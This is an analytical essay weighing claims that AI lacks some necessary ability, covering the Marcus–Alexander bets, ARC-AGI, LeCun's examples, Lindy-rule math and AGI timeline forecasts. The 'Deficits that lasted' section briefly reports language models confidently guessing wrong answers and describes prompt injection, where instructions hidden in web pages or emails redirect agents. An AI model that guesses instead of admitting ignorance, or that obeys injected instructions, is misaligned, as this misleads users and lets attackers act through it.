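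In January 2020 Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 had failed. When asked to complete a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and adding another, GPT-2 gave a total of five. Marcus concluded that the system's knowledge was superficial and that it was "time to consider investing in different approaches". In August he and Davis published a second list, about GPT-3. In one example, GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" after a person in the story added a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drank it.

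Two years later Alexander, in *My Bet*, gave nine of the GPT-2 prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking is. He also tried similar prompts to make sure that OpenAI hadn't just added the answers. The newer version earned 4.5 points on six prompts from the second list that the original GPT-3 had failed. Alexander described a cycle in which critics say a task needs true intelligence, a bigger model does the task, and the critics find a slightly harder one. He didn't think this proved Marcus wrong. A critic could be right that a chatbot has no real intelligence even if the next version fixes each example of its stupidity, but then the examples aren't evidence of what is missing.

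In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus raised a good statistical objection, which he credited to Davis. Alexander had retested only the questions that the old model got wrong, so he couldn't see any that the new one had started to get wrong. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 60% of the time and never improves. It fails about 40 questions out of 100, and if someone retests only those 40, it gets about 24 right, which looks like a rise from 0% to 60%. Davis reran the full second list and found a much smaller improvement, with some answers worse than before.

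Marcus also argued that the general problems remained, even if particular sentences no longer caused failures. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, declined the bet because he agreed that they would, but he doubted that such failures showed a missing component. When he put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, she got 73% and GPT-3 got 63%, yet nobody would say that a five-year-old lacks the part of the mind that models the world.

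Alexander then made five predictions, two of them about what AGI would need. He gave a 66% chance that it would descend from current deep learning without people deliberately adding symbolic systems of the kind Marcus favors, and a 40% chance that it would need no further paradigm shift, beyond things like sensors and longer context windows. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus accepted both as bets. He put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90% and the chance that it needs symbol manipulation at 80%.

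The bets can't be settled until AGI arrives, and Marcus and Alexander may well disagree about who has won. Marcus said he would count it as a paradigm shift if the LLM became one component of a larger system that could write symbolic statements to a memory and read them back. GPT-6 Astra did something like this when it kept notes on ARC-AGI-3's games and wrote programs to predict them. But Alexander's 66% prediction ruled out only symbolic systems that people add on purpose, and Astra came up with its notes and programs itself.

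Marcus also said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a model just like GPT-3 but bigger could read whole novels, watch whole movies and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. He expected even a "GPT-10" to fail at this. Nobody is likely to run the test, because AI companies now add reinforcement learning and tools to their models, and a success by one of these systems wouldn't meet his condition that only size had changed.

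### The bet on image composition

Alexander made a better-defined bet with a reader called Vitor. In 2022 the image generator DALL-E 2 often attached details to the wrong object. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought it made these mistakes because it lacked an internal world model, and that truly fixing them was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix the problem. They bet $100 on five prompts. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, the best image model got every detail right in at least one of ten images for three of the prompts.

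| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 | Surge AI's raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Edwin Chen of Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with the bet's referee |

Alexander was right about the outcome but too optimistic about the speed. After three months he announced victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, but he had to withdraw the claim when raters at the data-labeling company Surge AI rejected most of the pictures. Forecasters were also too optimistic. The community forecast on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) stood at 90%, but Chen (2024) ruled in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that no model had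 won. The system that passed all five prompts generated images within an LLM, while DALL-E 2 was a separate image model, so the improvement came from a change of design as well as from scaling.

In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander described the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won but denied that five prompts could show mastery, especially as they had been public for three years and could have been in the training data. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had reported a similar failure with a picture of a fox, a raven, a key, a basketball and a newspaper headline.

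Marcus is right that "mastery" was too strong. He predicted that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, but he didn't say how often a system would have to fail for that to be true. If a system succeeds on 99% of hard prompts, someone who tries 100 of them has a 63% chance of finding a failure.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first ARC test in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new from very little data. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Memorized answers help little because each puzzle has its own rule.

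On Chollet's ARC-AGI test, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, even though LLMs had grown enormously. Chollet argued that scaling LLMs would not solve the test, and he was right about pretraining alone. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on a limited budget and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this a breakthrough but said o3 was not AGI.

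ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Ordinary people averaged 60% on it, while o3 got about 3%. In July, Marcus cited AI's poor results as evidence that it still hadn't mastered composition. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%. The first version had lasted five years before AI systems scored well on it, the second less than one year, and ARC-AGI-3 a matter of months.

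Critics were right that pretraining wouldn't be enough for ARC-AGI-1, but those who also expected a long wait were wrong, because a new training method and more running time supplied the missing ability. The premise that the ability couldn't be added therefore failed in this case.

### Deficits that lasted

Some deficits have been much harder to fix. In 2013 researchers led by Christian Szegedy found that image classifiers could be fooled by changes too small for a person to notice. Such deliberately misleading inputs, called adversarial, also defeat very strong systems. In 2023 an amateur Go player won 14 of 15 games against a superhuman program using a strategy that another AI had discovered. The program's developers trained it against that strategy, but researchers then found new ways to beat it. The equivalent for LLM agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in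 a web page or email that the agent reads. OpenAI said in December 2025 that this problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved, which matters for any firm that wants to let an agent spend money.

LLMs have also kept guessing when they don't know the answer. Marcus raised this within weeks of ChatGPT's release in 2022, and in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* he wrote that scaling had not come close to fixing it. In the autumn of 2026, Artificial Analysis measured how often models guessed on questions that they couldn't answer correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 50%, Gemini 4 Carbon 11% and Gemini 4 Argon 4%. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each knew half the answers, Astra would give about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions and Argon would give two. So LLMs can largely avoid guessing, but some of the strongest still guess often.

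The record on learning from few examples is mixed. In a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun asked why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when a computer can't do it after millions of hours of simulated practice. He answered that people bring background knowledge of how the world works. LLMs can now pick up a puzzle's rule from three examples, and on EBR-bench the newest ones improve with ten plays of a board game, but no machine has learned to drive in 20 hours. In a 2024 interview on the same podcast, LeCun added the examples of clearing a table and filling the dishwasher, which robots still can't do reliably.

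LeCun also said in 2022 that the need for so much trial and error was "why we don't have self driving cars". That was already a little out of date, because Waymo had opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. By 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Waymo relied on detailed maps, expensive sensors, enormous amounts of driving data and remote staff who can advise the cars in unclear situations, rather than on a system that learns the way teenagers do.

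Optimists made worse forecasts than skeptics about self-driving cars. Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he promised a million robotaxis for the following year, but neither happened. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives self-driving cars as its prime example of work where being right 90% of the time has little economic value. A service that handled 99.9% of its 250,000 weekly rides safely would still have 250 dangerous rides a week. Impressive demonstrations therefore arrived years before a usable product.

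### The record

In his best-known example from 2022, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves the objects on it, because no text explains this. GPT-4 answered such questions easily a year later.

| Year | Who, and what was missing | Test | Passed | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Dreyfus: human-style processing, for chess and much else | None set; beating the world champion would do | 1997 | Faster search, special chips, expert rules |
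| 1969 | Minsky and Papert: a useful way to extend perceptrons | Train networks with several layers | 1986 | New training method |
| 2011 | Levesque: common sense | Winograd schemas | 2019 | Pretraining on more text, then further training |
| 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues: resistance to adversarial inputs | Classify slightly altered images | No | None yet |
| 2019 | Chollet: learning new rules from few examples | ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Reasoning training, more running time |
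| 2020 | Marcus: reliable models of the world | Two lists of prompts | Mostly, 2022 | Scaling and human feedback |
| 2022 | LeCun: physical knowledge that text leaves out | The pushed table | 2023 | Scaling and human feedback |
| 2022 | LeCun: background knowledge for fast learning | Learn to drive in 20 hours | No | None yet |
| 2022 | Vitor: a world model for composing images | Three of five prompts | 2025 | Image generation within an LLM |
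| 2022 | Marcus: reliability without made-up answers | None set | Varies by model | Unclear |
| 2024 | LeCun: everyday physical skill | Clear the table, fill the dishwasher | No | None yet |
| 2025 | ARC Prize: learning harder rules from few examples | ARC-AGI-2 | 2026 | Better reasoning models |

Eight of the twelve rows end in a pass or something close to it, but that doesn't mean two thirds of such claims fail. These claims are famous, and claims often become famous because they turned out to be wrong. Alexander wrote a long post when he won his bet, but hardly anyone writes one about a skeptic who was right, as Dreyfus was in 1965 about the next ten years. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967, but that took 30 years longer.

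The number also depends on how one reads vague claims. Dreyfus's claim counts as a failure if it was about chess and digital computers, and as a success if it was about hand-written rules. Marcus's 15 retested prompts could count as one claim or 15. In a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun says that reaching human-level AI by just scaling up LLMs is "just not going to happen", which gives no test to put in the table.

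Passing a test may also not show the ability that the critic had in mind. Models that beat the original Winograd schemas did much worse on the filtered set, so some of their success came from word associations. This defense of the critics has limits, since later models did much better on the filtered set too.

The rows are also not independent pieces of evidence. Larger pretrained models account for most of the success on the Winograd schemas, Marcus's lists and the pushed table, so these three are close to a single mistake about how far pretraining would go. Many people made that mistake. Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the gains from GPT-3's size had surprised most people, including him. Reasoning models account for the success on both ARC tests. The unmet tests also overlap, because driving and dishwashers both require skill in the physical world.

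The record also overstates how much faster AI is overcoming its deficits. The old claims took decades to be proven wrong, and the recent ones took a year or two. Some of that speedup is real, as the three ARC tests suggest, but a claim from 2024 can appear in the "passed" column only if AI gained the missing ability within two years. Claims from the same period that take longer to be proven wrong are not in that column yet.

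### Moving the goalposts

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the burden of proof now lies with people who say LLMs lack some ability. He argues that experts have repeatedly said LLMs can't do something without a new paradigm, and that LLMs have done it a year or two later. When someone names a new ability that LLMs lack, he asks whether the difference is one of kind or of degree, how to measure progress toward that ability, and whether there has been any. If there hasn't, he asks whether something other than a missing paradigm could explain the delay, since progress on ARC-AGI was very slow until 2024 and then very fast.

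In reply, one opponent compared LLMs to search engines. A search engine can bring up a superb poem in a few keystrokes, but nobody who knew how it worked would see that as progress toward writing poetry. Another agreed that LLMs had surprised people but denied that this supports a forecast as specific as AGI within two or three years.

Kokotajlo's argument is strong against claims that resemble the ones that failed, such as that LLMs can't learn some fact or solve some kind of short, checkable puzzle. It is weaker against claims about physical skill, resistance to attack or learning a job over months, where critics have a better record. His questions are useful in both cases because a critic has to say what would count as progress to answer them.

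In December 2025, Patel defended moving the goalposts for AGI. He wrote that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. In his view, researchers had solved general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning, which he had thought would be enough for AGI. Yet AI still didn't meet his definition of AGI, the ability to fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and AI companies were not earning trillions. He concluded that intelligence and work involve more than he had realized. He wrote that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people with short timelines, but more useful at the rate predicted by people with long timelines.

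Patel's revisions were reasonable because he always had the same outcome in mind, a system that could do people's jobs and would earn accordingly, and changed only his theory of what such a system needs. But the same history is a reason to doubt his latest theory. If he was wrong three times about which abilities would be enough, he may be wrong about continual learning too, and he said he expected to be naming other missing abilities by 2030. So his argument supports the claim that something is missing much better than it supports any claim about which ability is missing. Someone who doesn't know what is missing also can't say how long it will take to add, so the non-addability premise has no support.

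A critic who names a new missing ability is revising honestly if they admit that AI has passed the old test, explain why passing it didn't bring the expected results, and say in advance what systems will still fail at and until when. Marcus did much of this when he accepted that GPT-6 Astra builds world models, and his bet with Miles Brundage ends in 2027. He claims that his goalposts haven't moved since a book he and Davis published in 2019. That is fair for broad categories such as physical and causal reasoning, but claims about those categories can't be tested until someone specifies tasks for them.

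The claim that AI lacks a necessary ability becomes untestable if critics treat every success as proof that the task never needed real intelligence. The opposing view can be untestable too. Alexander holds that understanding is only the matching of deeper and deeper patterns, and that bigger systems will match deeper ones. Without a date, no failure can disprove that view. Predictions that self-driving cars would arrive "next year" were similarly repeated for a decade.

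Patel forecasts significant progress on continual learning and AI revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030, and he could be wrong in either direction. If AI companies earn trillions by then while their models still can't learn on the job, continual learning wasn't necessary for the revenue threshold. If models learn on the job as well as people do and revenue stays in the tens of billions, he picked the wrong missing ability.

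## Putting odds on the argument

Patel's even odds on continual learning by 2032 are odds on one premise. To get odds on the conclusion, a critic has to put a number on all three premises and multiply them:

P(the lack of X blocks the impact until H) = P(AI lacks X) × P(the impact requires X, given that AI lacks it) × P(nobody supplies X by H, given both)

Suppose X is continual learning, H is 2035, and the impact is the growth threshold, an economy that doubles every few years. A critic might be 90% sure that AI lacks X, 60% sure that such growth requires it, and 50% sure that nobody will supply it in time. Multiplying these gives 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27. This critic thinks each premise is at least as likely to be true as false, but should bet almost three to one against the conclusion.

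The last factor is broader than the non-addability premise because it covers every way of supplying X, including an invention as large as the transformer. It also has to leave time for firms to use the ability, so if that takes two years, someone has to supply X by 2033. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expected this delay to be short for continual learning, because copies of a model could pool what each had learned in a different job.

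| What changes | AI lacks X | Impact requires X | Nobody supplies X by H | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 27% |
| Certainty that AI lacks X | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30% |
| Revenue threshold | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14% |
| Full automation | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 43% |
| X is easy to add | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 11% |
| X is hard to add | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 43% |

People argue most about whether AI lacks X, but raising that premise from 90% to 100% adds only three points to the result. The premise matters more when the evidence has turned against it. GPT-6 Astra keeps symbolic records of the games it plays, so someone whose X is Marcus's symbolic record might now give the premise 10%, which lowers the result to 3%.

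Full automation makes the necessity premise almost certain, but it also requires a stricter X. An AI that learns a job as well as a person does is harder to build than one that learns it well enough for the product to sell. A critic who raises the last factor from 0.5 to 0.65 for that reason gets 56%.

"Given both" means the critic has to assume that AI companies need X to capture a large part of the world's wages, and then estimate how long AI would lack it. Companies would spend heavily on X in that case, which makes a short wait more likely. But if the economy can't do without X, it may also be a deeper ability than it looks, which makes a long wait more likely.

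The 27% covers only the chance that X prevents AI from transforming the economy by 2035. Even if X doesn't, slow adoption, a shortage of chips or some other missing ability could. If the chance of that is 40%, the total chance of no transformation by 2035 is 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.4, or about 56%. Someone can reasonably doubt that transformation is near and still think the argument from X is weak.

### Deriving the Lindy rule

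The last factor is the hardest to estimate, because nobody knows how long an invention will take. Scott Alexander argues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) that Lindy's law is the right default for someone who knows nothing about a process. He imagines walking past a geyser that, according to a sign, last erupted 100,000 years ago. Under Lindy's law, the chance that it erupts within the next year is about one in 100,000.

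The rule follows from one assumption, that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between the last advance and the next:

1. Let a be the number of years since the last advance and L the unknown length of the whole gap.
2. The share of the gap that has already passed is a/L. By the assumption, it is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.
3. The remaining wait is longer than t years exactly when L is greater than a + t, which means that a/L is less than a/(a + t).
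4. The chance of that is a/(a + t).

The chance is one half when t = a and three quarters when t = a/3. For the transformer, a = 9, which gives Alexander's nine-year median and 25% chance within three years.

The range around that median is very wide. The astrophysicist Richard Gott published the same rule in 1993 and used it to give ranges for how much longer something will last. The ranges should be right 95% of the time, and they run from 1/39 of the thing's present age to 39 times that age. For the transformer, that is 12 weeks to 351 years.

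The physicist Carlton Caves objects in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that Gott's argument doesn't lead to any prediction, and that nothing justifies using the rule indiscriminately. The assumption in step 2 is reasonable only for someone who knows nothing about how long such gaps usually last. Someone who meets a 90-year-old shouldn't give her even odds of reaching 180. For AI, we have a little evidence about the usual gaps. The landmarks that Alexander lists after 1967 came 43, 7, 5 and 2 years apart, which would suggest a short wait. But his list probably includes smaller advances closer to the present, which alone would make the gaps shrink.

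The odds also depend on how Lindy's law is worded. Alexander says that a process continues "on average" about as long as it already has. Under the formula a/(a + t), this is true of the median wait, but the mean is infinite because very long waits are too likely. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which concerns how long signs of alien technology might last, starts instead from a mean remaining lifetime proportional to the present age. If the mean wait equals the age, the chance of waiting more than t years becomes (a/(a + t))², and the median wait after the transformer drops from 9 years to 3.7.

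### Which clock to use

A critic who thinks the missing ability is continual learning could date the problem to 1989, when the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting. The problem would then be 37 years old, so the median wait for a solution would be another 37 years, and the chance of a solution would reach 25% only after about 12. The last column below shows the formula's result for each starting date, with H ten years away and the other two factors at 0.9 and 0.6.

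| Clock starts with | Age in years | 25% chance within | Median wait | Nobody supplies X in ten years | Deficit blocks impact for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 17% | 9% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 47% | 26% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 62% | 33% |
| Catastrophic forgetting, 1989 | 37 | 12 years | 37 years | 79% | 43% |

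The transformer clock measures the wait for any advance of that size, but such an advance might not provide continual learning. If each one has a chance q of providing it, the chance of waiting more than t years for continual learning rises to a/(a + qt). If q is one half, the median wait doubles to 18 years. If q is one quarter, it is 36 years, almost the same as the forgetting clock gives.

The forgetting clock tracks the right problem, but it gives every year equal weight. In the 1990s, few people worked on forgetting, and no company had a product that would have earned more if forgetting were solved. One correction is to count effort instead of years. If A is all the effort spent since the clock started and B is the effort expected over the next t years, the chance that the wait is longer than t is A/(A + B). If effort grows by 10% a year, the median wait is 4.8 years by the transformer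 clock and 7.1 by the forgetting clock. At 30% a year, the medians are 2.5 and 2.6 years, and the clock's start date hardly matters because most of the effort came in the past few years.

These short waits assume that each unit of effort produces as much progress as the last. Problems usually get harder as researchers solve the easy parts, and Alexander thinks that growing numbers of researchers usually only keep the time between advances about constant, in which case the plain rule holds. He expects AI to advance faster than this, partly because AI systems will soon do some of the research, so he treats the Lindy estimate as an upper bound.

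That is too confident for continual learning, because most of the money goes elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten itself says that the leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while scaling LLMs still works. One reason, Javed says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, is that a new kind of learning algorithm would at first perform worse than existing models, and he doesn't think companies that depend on a product can accept getting worse before they get better. He and Sutton are starting with only a few people at Oak Lab. So the growth in total AI spending overstates the growth in effort on X, at least until scaling stalls and companies move their money.

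AI could speed up the search most if the necessary ideas already exist separately, because current models are very good at combining ideas from neighboring fields. Patel reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since several groups had already found its central mechanism useful. If AI doubled the speed of work on X from now on, the median wait would fall to 4.5 years by the transformer clock and 18.5 years by the forgetting clock.

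### More than one missing piece

Critics who say AI lacks one necessary ability may be undercounting. Suppose AI needs two more abilities, each has even odds of arriving by H, and progress on one has no effect on the other. The chance that both arrive by H is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. By the transformer clock, the median wait is 9 years for one ability and about 22 for both.

Continual learning may itself consist of two abilities, keeping old skills and learning new ones from few examples. A reader of Astral Codex Ten points out that if a person needs five to ten demonstrations, an agent that learned 100 times more slowly would need 500 to 1,000, and nobody would want to train it. Sutton also names two missing pieces, a network that can keep learning and a way for it to form its own abstractions, as elite athletes do when they invent private terms for their movements.

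Sutton says forgetting is "totally curable". His cure gives every weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely move when the network sees a new example, and regularly adds new units with random weights, so that the network can keep developing new features. He hopes to combine these methods within a couple of years. But Javed says they won't work on a finished model, so someone would have to train a new one from scratch, which is expensive and delays any benefit.

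Sutton believes that continual learning would make the later steps of his plan possible, so the two abilities aren't independent. Automated AI research would link them too. Suppose AI research has a 50% chance of being automated by H, and each ability has a 90% chance of arriving by then if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. Each ability still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of getting both is 41%, compared with 25% if they were independent.

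Listing more missing abilities can also make a weak case look strong. If each of the four abilities in this debate has a 27% chance of blocking the impact, and the four are independent, the chance that at least one does is 72%. But they aren't independent, since a lack of practical grounding and a weak physical world model block the same work.

### What forecasters expect

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, in March 2025. Of these, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered only one way of supplying X and set no date, though critics often cite the result as the expert consensus. A respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect modest research to close the gap by 2030. Respondents also answered before most of the progress described in this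 report.

In a February 2026 conversation with Patel (*Dario Amodei*), Amodei put the odds of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. He also had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would take one to three years. He assigned about half of the 10% left over from his ten-year estimate to events such as turmoil in several companies at once or an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and the rest to his doubt about tasks that are hard to check. Later in the conversation he put the ten-year figure at 95% to 99%, so the difference between 90% and 99% probably doesn't mean much.

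Amodei's spending was more cautious than his forecast. If Anthropic's revenue had kept growing tenfold a year, it would have reached $1 trillion by the end of 2027. He said he couldn't buy enough computing power for that, because the company would go bankrupt if growth came even a year late. The spending and the forecast are consistent, since he was less sure when customers would pay than when the technology would work.

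In December 2025, Patel called himself "moderately bearish in the short term", and early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November he forecast it by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. Besides the progress in mathematics, he cited Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. In the formula, the lack factor stays near 1, but the chance that nobody supplies X by 2030 falls sharply.

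Forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, moved almost as far in much less time. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

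The forecasters revised their forecast mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They were right to revise the forecast, but such a large miss over three months is a reason to spread the new odds widely, and they couldn't settle on an explanation for it.

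Other forecasters disagree about how much to change their odds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, while Erdil puts it at 20%. These estimates aren't independent, because most of these forecasters read the same METR report in the same month.

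### The same test for the optimists

The opposite forecast, that nothing important is missing and transformation is near, also depends on premises. In the version most common in late 2026, they are:

1. AI will do AI research better than the best human researchers within a few years.
2. That research will supply every other ability the impact requires.
3. The economy will put the result to use by H, without being held up by physical work, regulation or a deliberate slowdown.

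Suppose H is the end of 2030, and an optimist gives these premises probabilities of 70%, 60% and 40%. The chance that AI reaches the growth threshold this way is then about 17%. For the revenue threshold, the last probability might be 80%, which raises the chance to about 34%. Optimists, like critics, therefore have to say which threshold they mean.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the evidence for the premise about research. METR described polls in which Anthropic staff used emoji to report how much AI sped up their work, with answers reaching 12 times in October. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40% of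 their colleagues or 30% of their computing power. He calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times for each researcher and 1.1 times for AI progress overall, though he expects the true effect to be somewhat larger. He adds that Google's models caught up in the autumn, which would be surprising if the companies with the best internal AI were pulling away.

He also points out that METR's report contains no evidence about the step from automated research to general ability. Javed explains why that step may be hard. He argues that to train a drone to navigate by echoes as a bat does, an expert would first have to decide what practice data to generate, unless the drone could learn from its own flights. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, likewise expects that models will become superhuman at engineering within a few years, and that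 this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models dramatically different in nature.

Patel has two answers. He and a student compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from better filtering and synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can work on without expertise in other fields. He also thinks that researchers can measure general ability directly, for example by how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. These are good answers for work on a screen, but they don't help much with Javed's drone, whose motors wear out in ways no simulation fully captures.

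Patel reports that Erdil expects AI in 2027 to beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The results will test part of this argument. If AI can beat the games but not fold the laundry at that speed, its general learning will have improved without removing the physical bottleneck.

### Too many stages, too few ingredients

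Splitting a forecast into premises can also mislead. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50% chance and multiplied them to get about 2%. Trump had passed four of the stages when the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized this estimate in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. Silver's numbers implied that Trump then had a 25% chance, but his chance on prediction markets was 74%.

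Yudkowsky identifies three errors people make when they multiply the probabilities of successive stages. They estimate each stage's probability from how things look today, when they should assume that every earlier stage has already succeeded. They overlook other routes to the same result. And they prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough stages. Four stages at 60% each give a combined probability of 13%, and eight give under 2%.

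All three errors can distort these calculations. The optimist's 17% leaves out the chance that transformation arrives without automated research, because ordinary models keep improving and firms keep adopting them. The critic's 60% for necessity would fall to 49% if someone split it into technical and economic necessity at 70% each, although nothing about the world had changed. Opponents of either side can lower its forecast this way, because each forecast requires several things to be true. A good check is to estimate the conclusion directly as well, and to look for a mistake if the two numbers are far apart.

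The method is sound when the probabilities are properly conditional. Jeff Kaufman (jefftk) replied to Yudkowsky in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Yudkowsky's worst example had been Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics (freezing people after death to revive them later) would work. Kaufman accepted that people can misuse the method but defended his own use of it. He had already revised his model by removing steps that were very likely to succeed and lowering the probability he had assigned to unspecified failures. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used such breakdowns all the time.

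The matching error is to ignore ingredients that nobody has named yet. An optimist can go through world models, causal reasoning, continual learning and grounding, find a plausible way to supply each, and conclude that nothing stands in the way. But Patel has been wrong three times about which abilities would be enough for AGI. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something happens again as (times it happened + 1)/(times it could have happened + 2). It gives an 80% chance that the next list is also incomplete, or 67% if his three errors count as one. The rule is as crude as Lindy's, but both numbers are far above the zero that the optimist assumes.

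Unnamed ingredients don't always cause delay, because some appear before anyone tries to produce them. Amodei remembers giving an early language model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a rough form of statistical regression that nobody had trained it to do.
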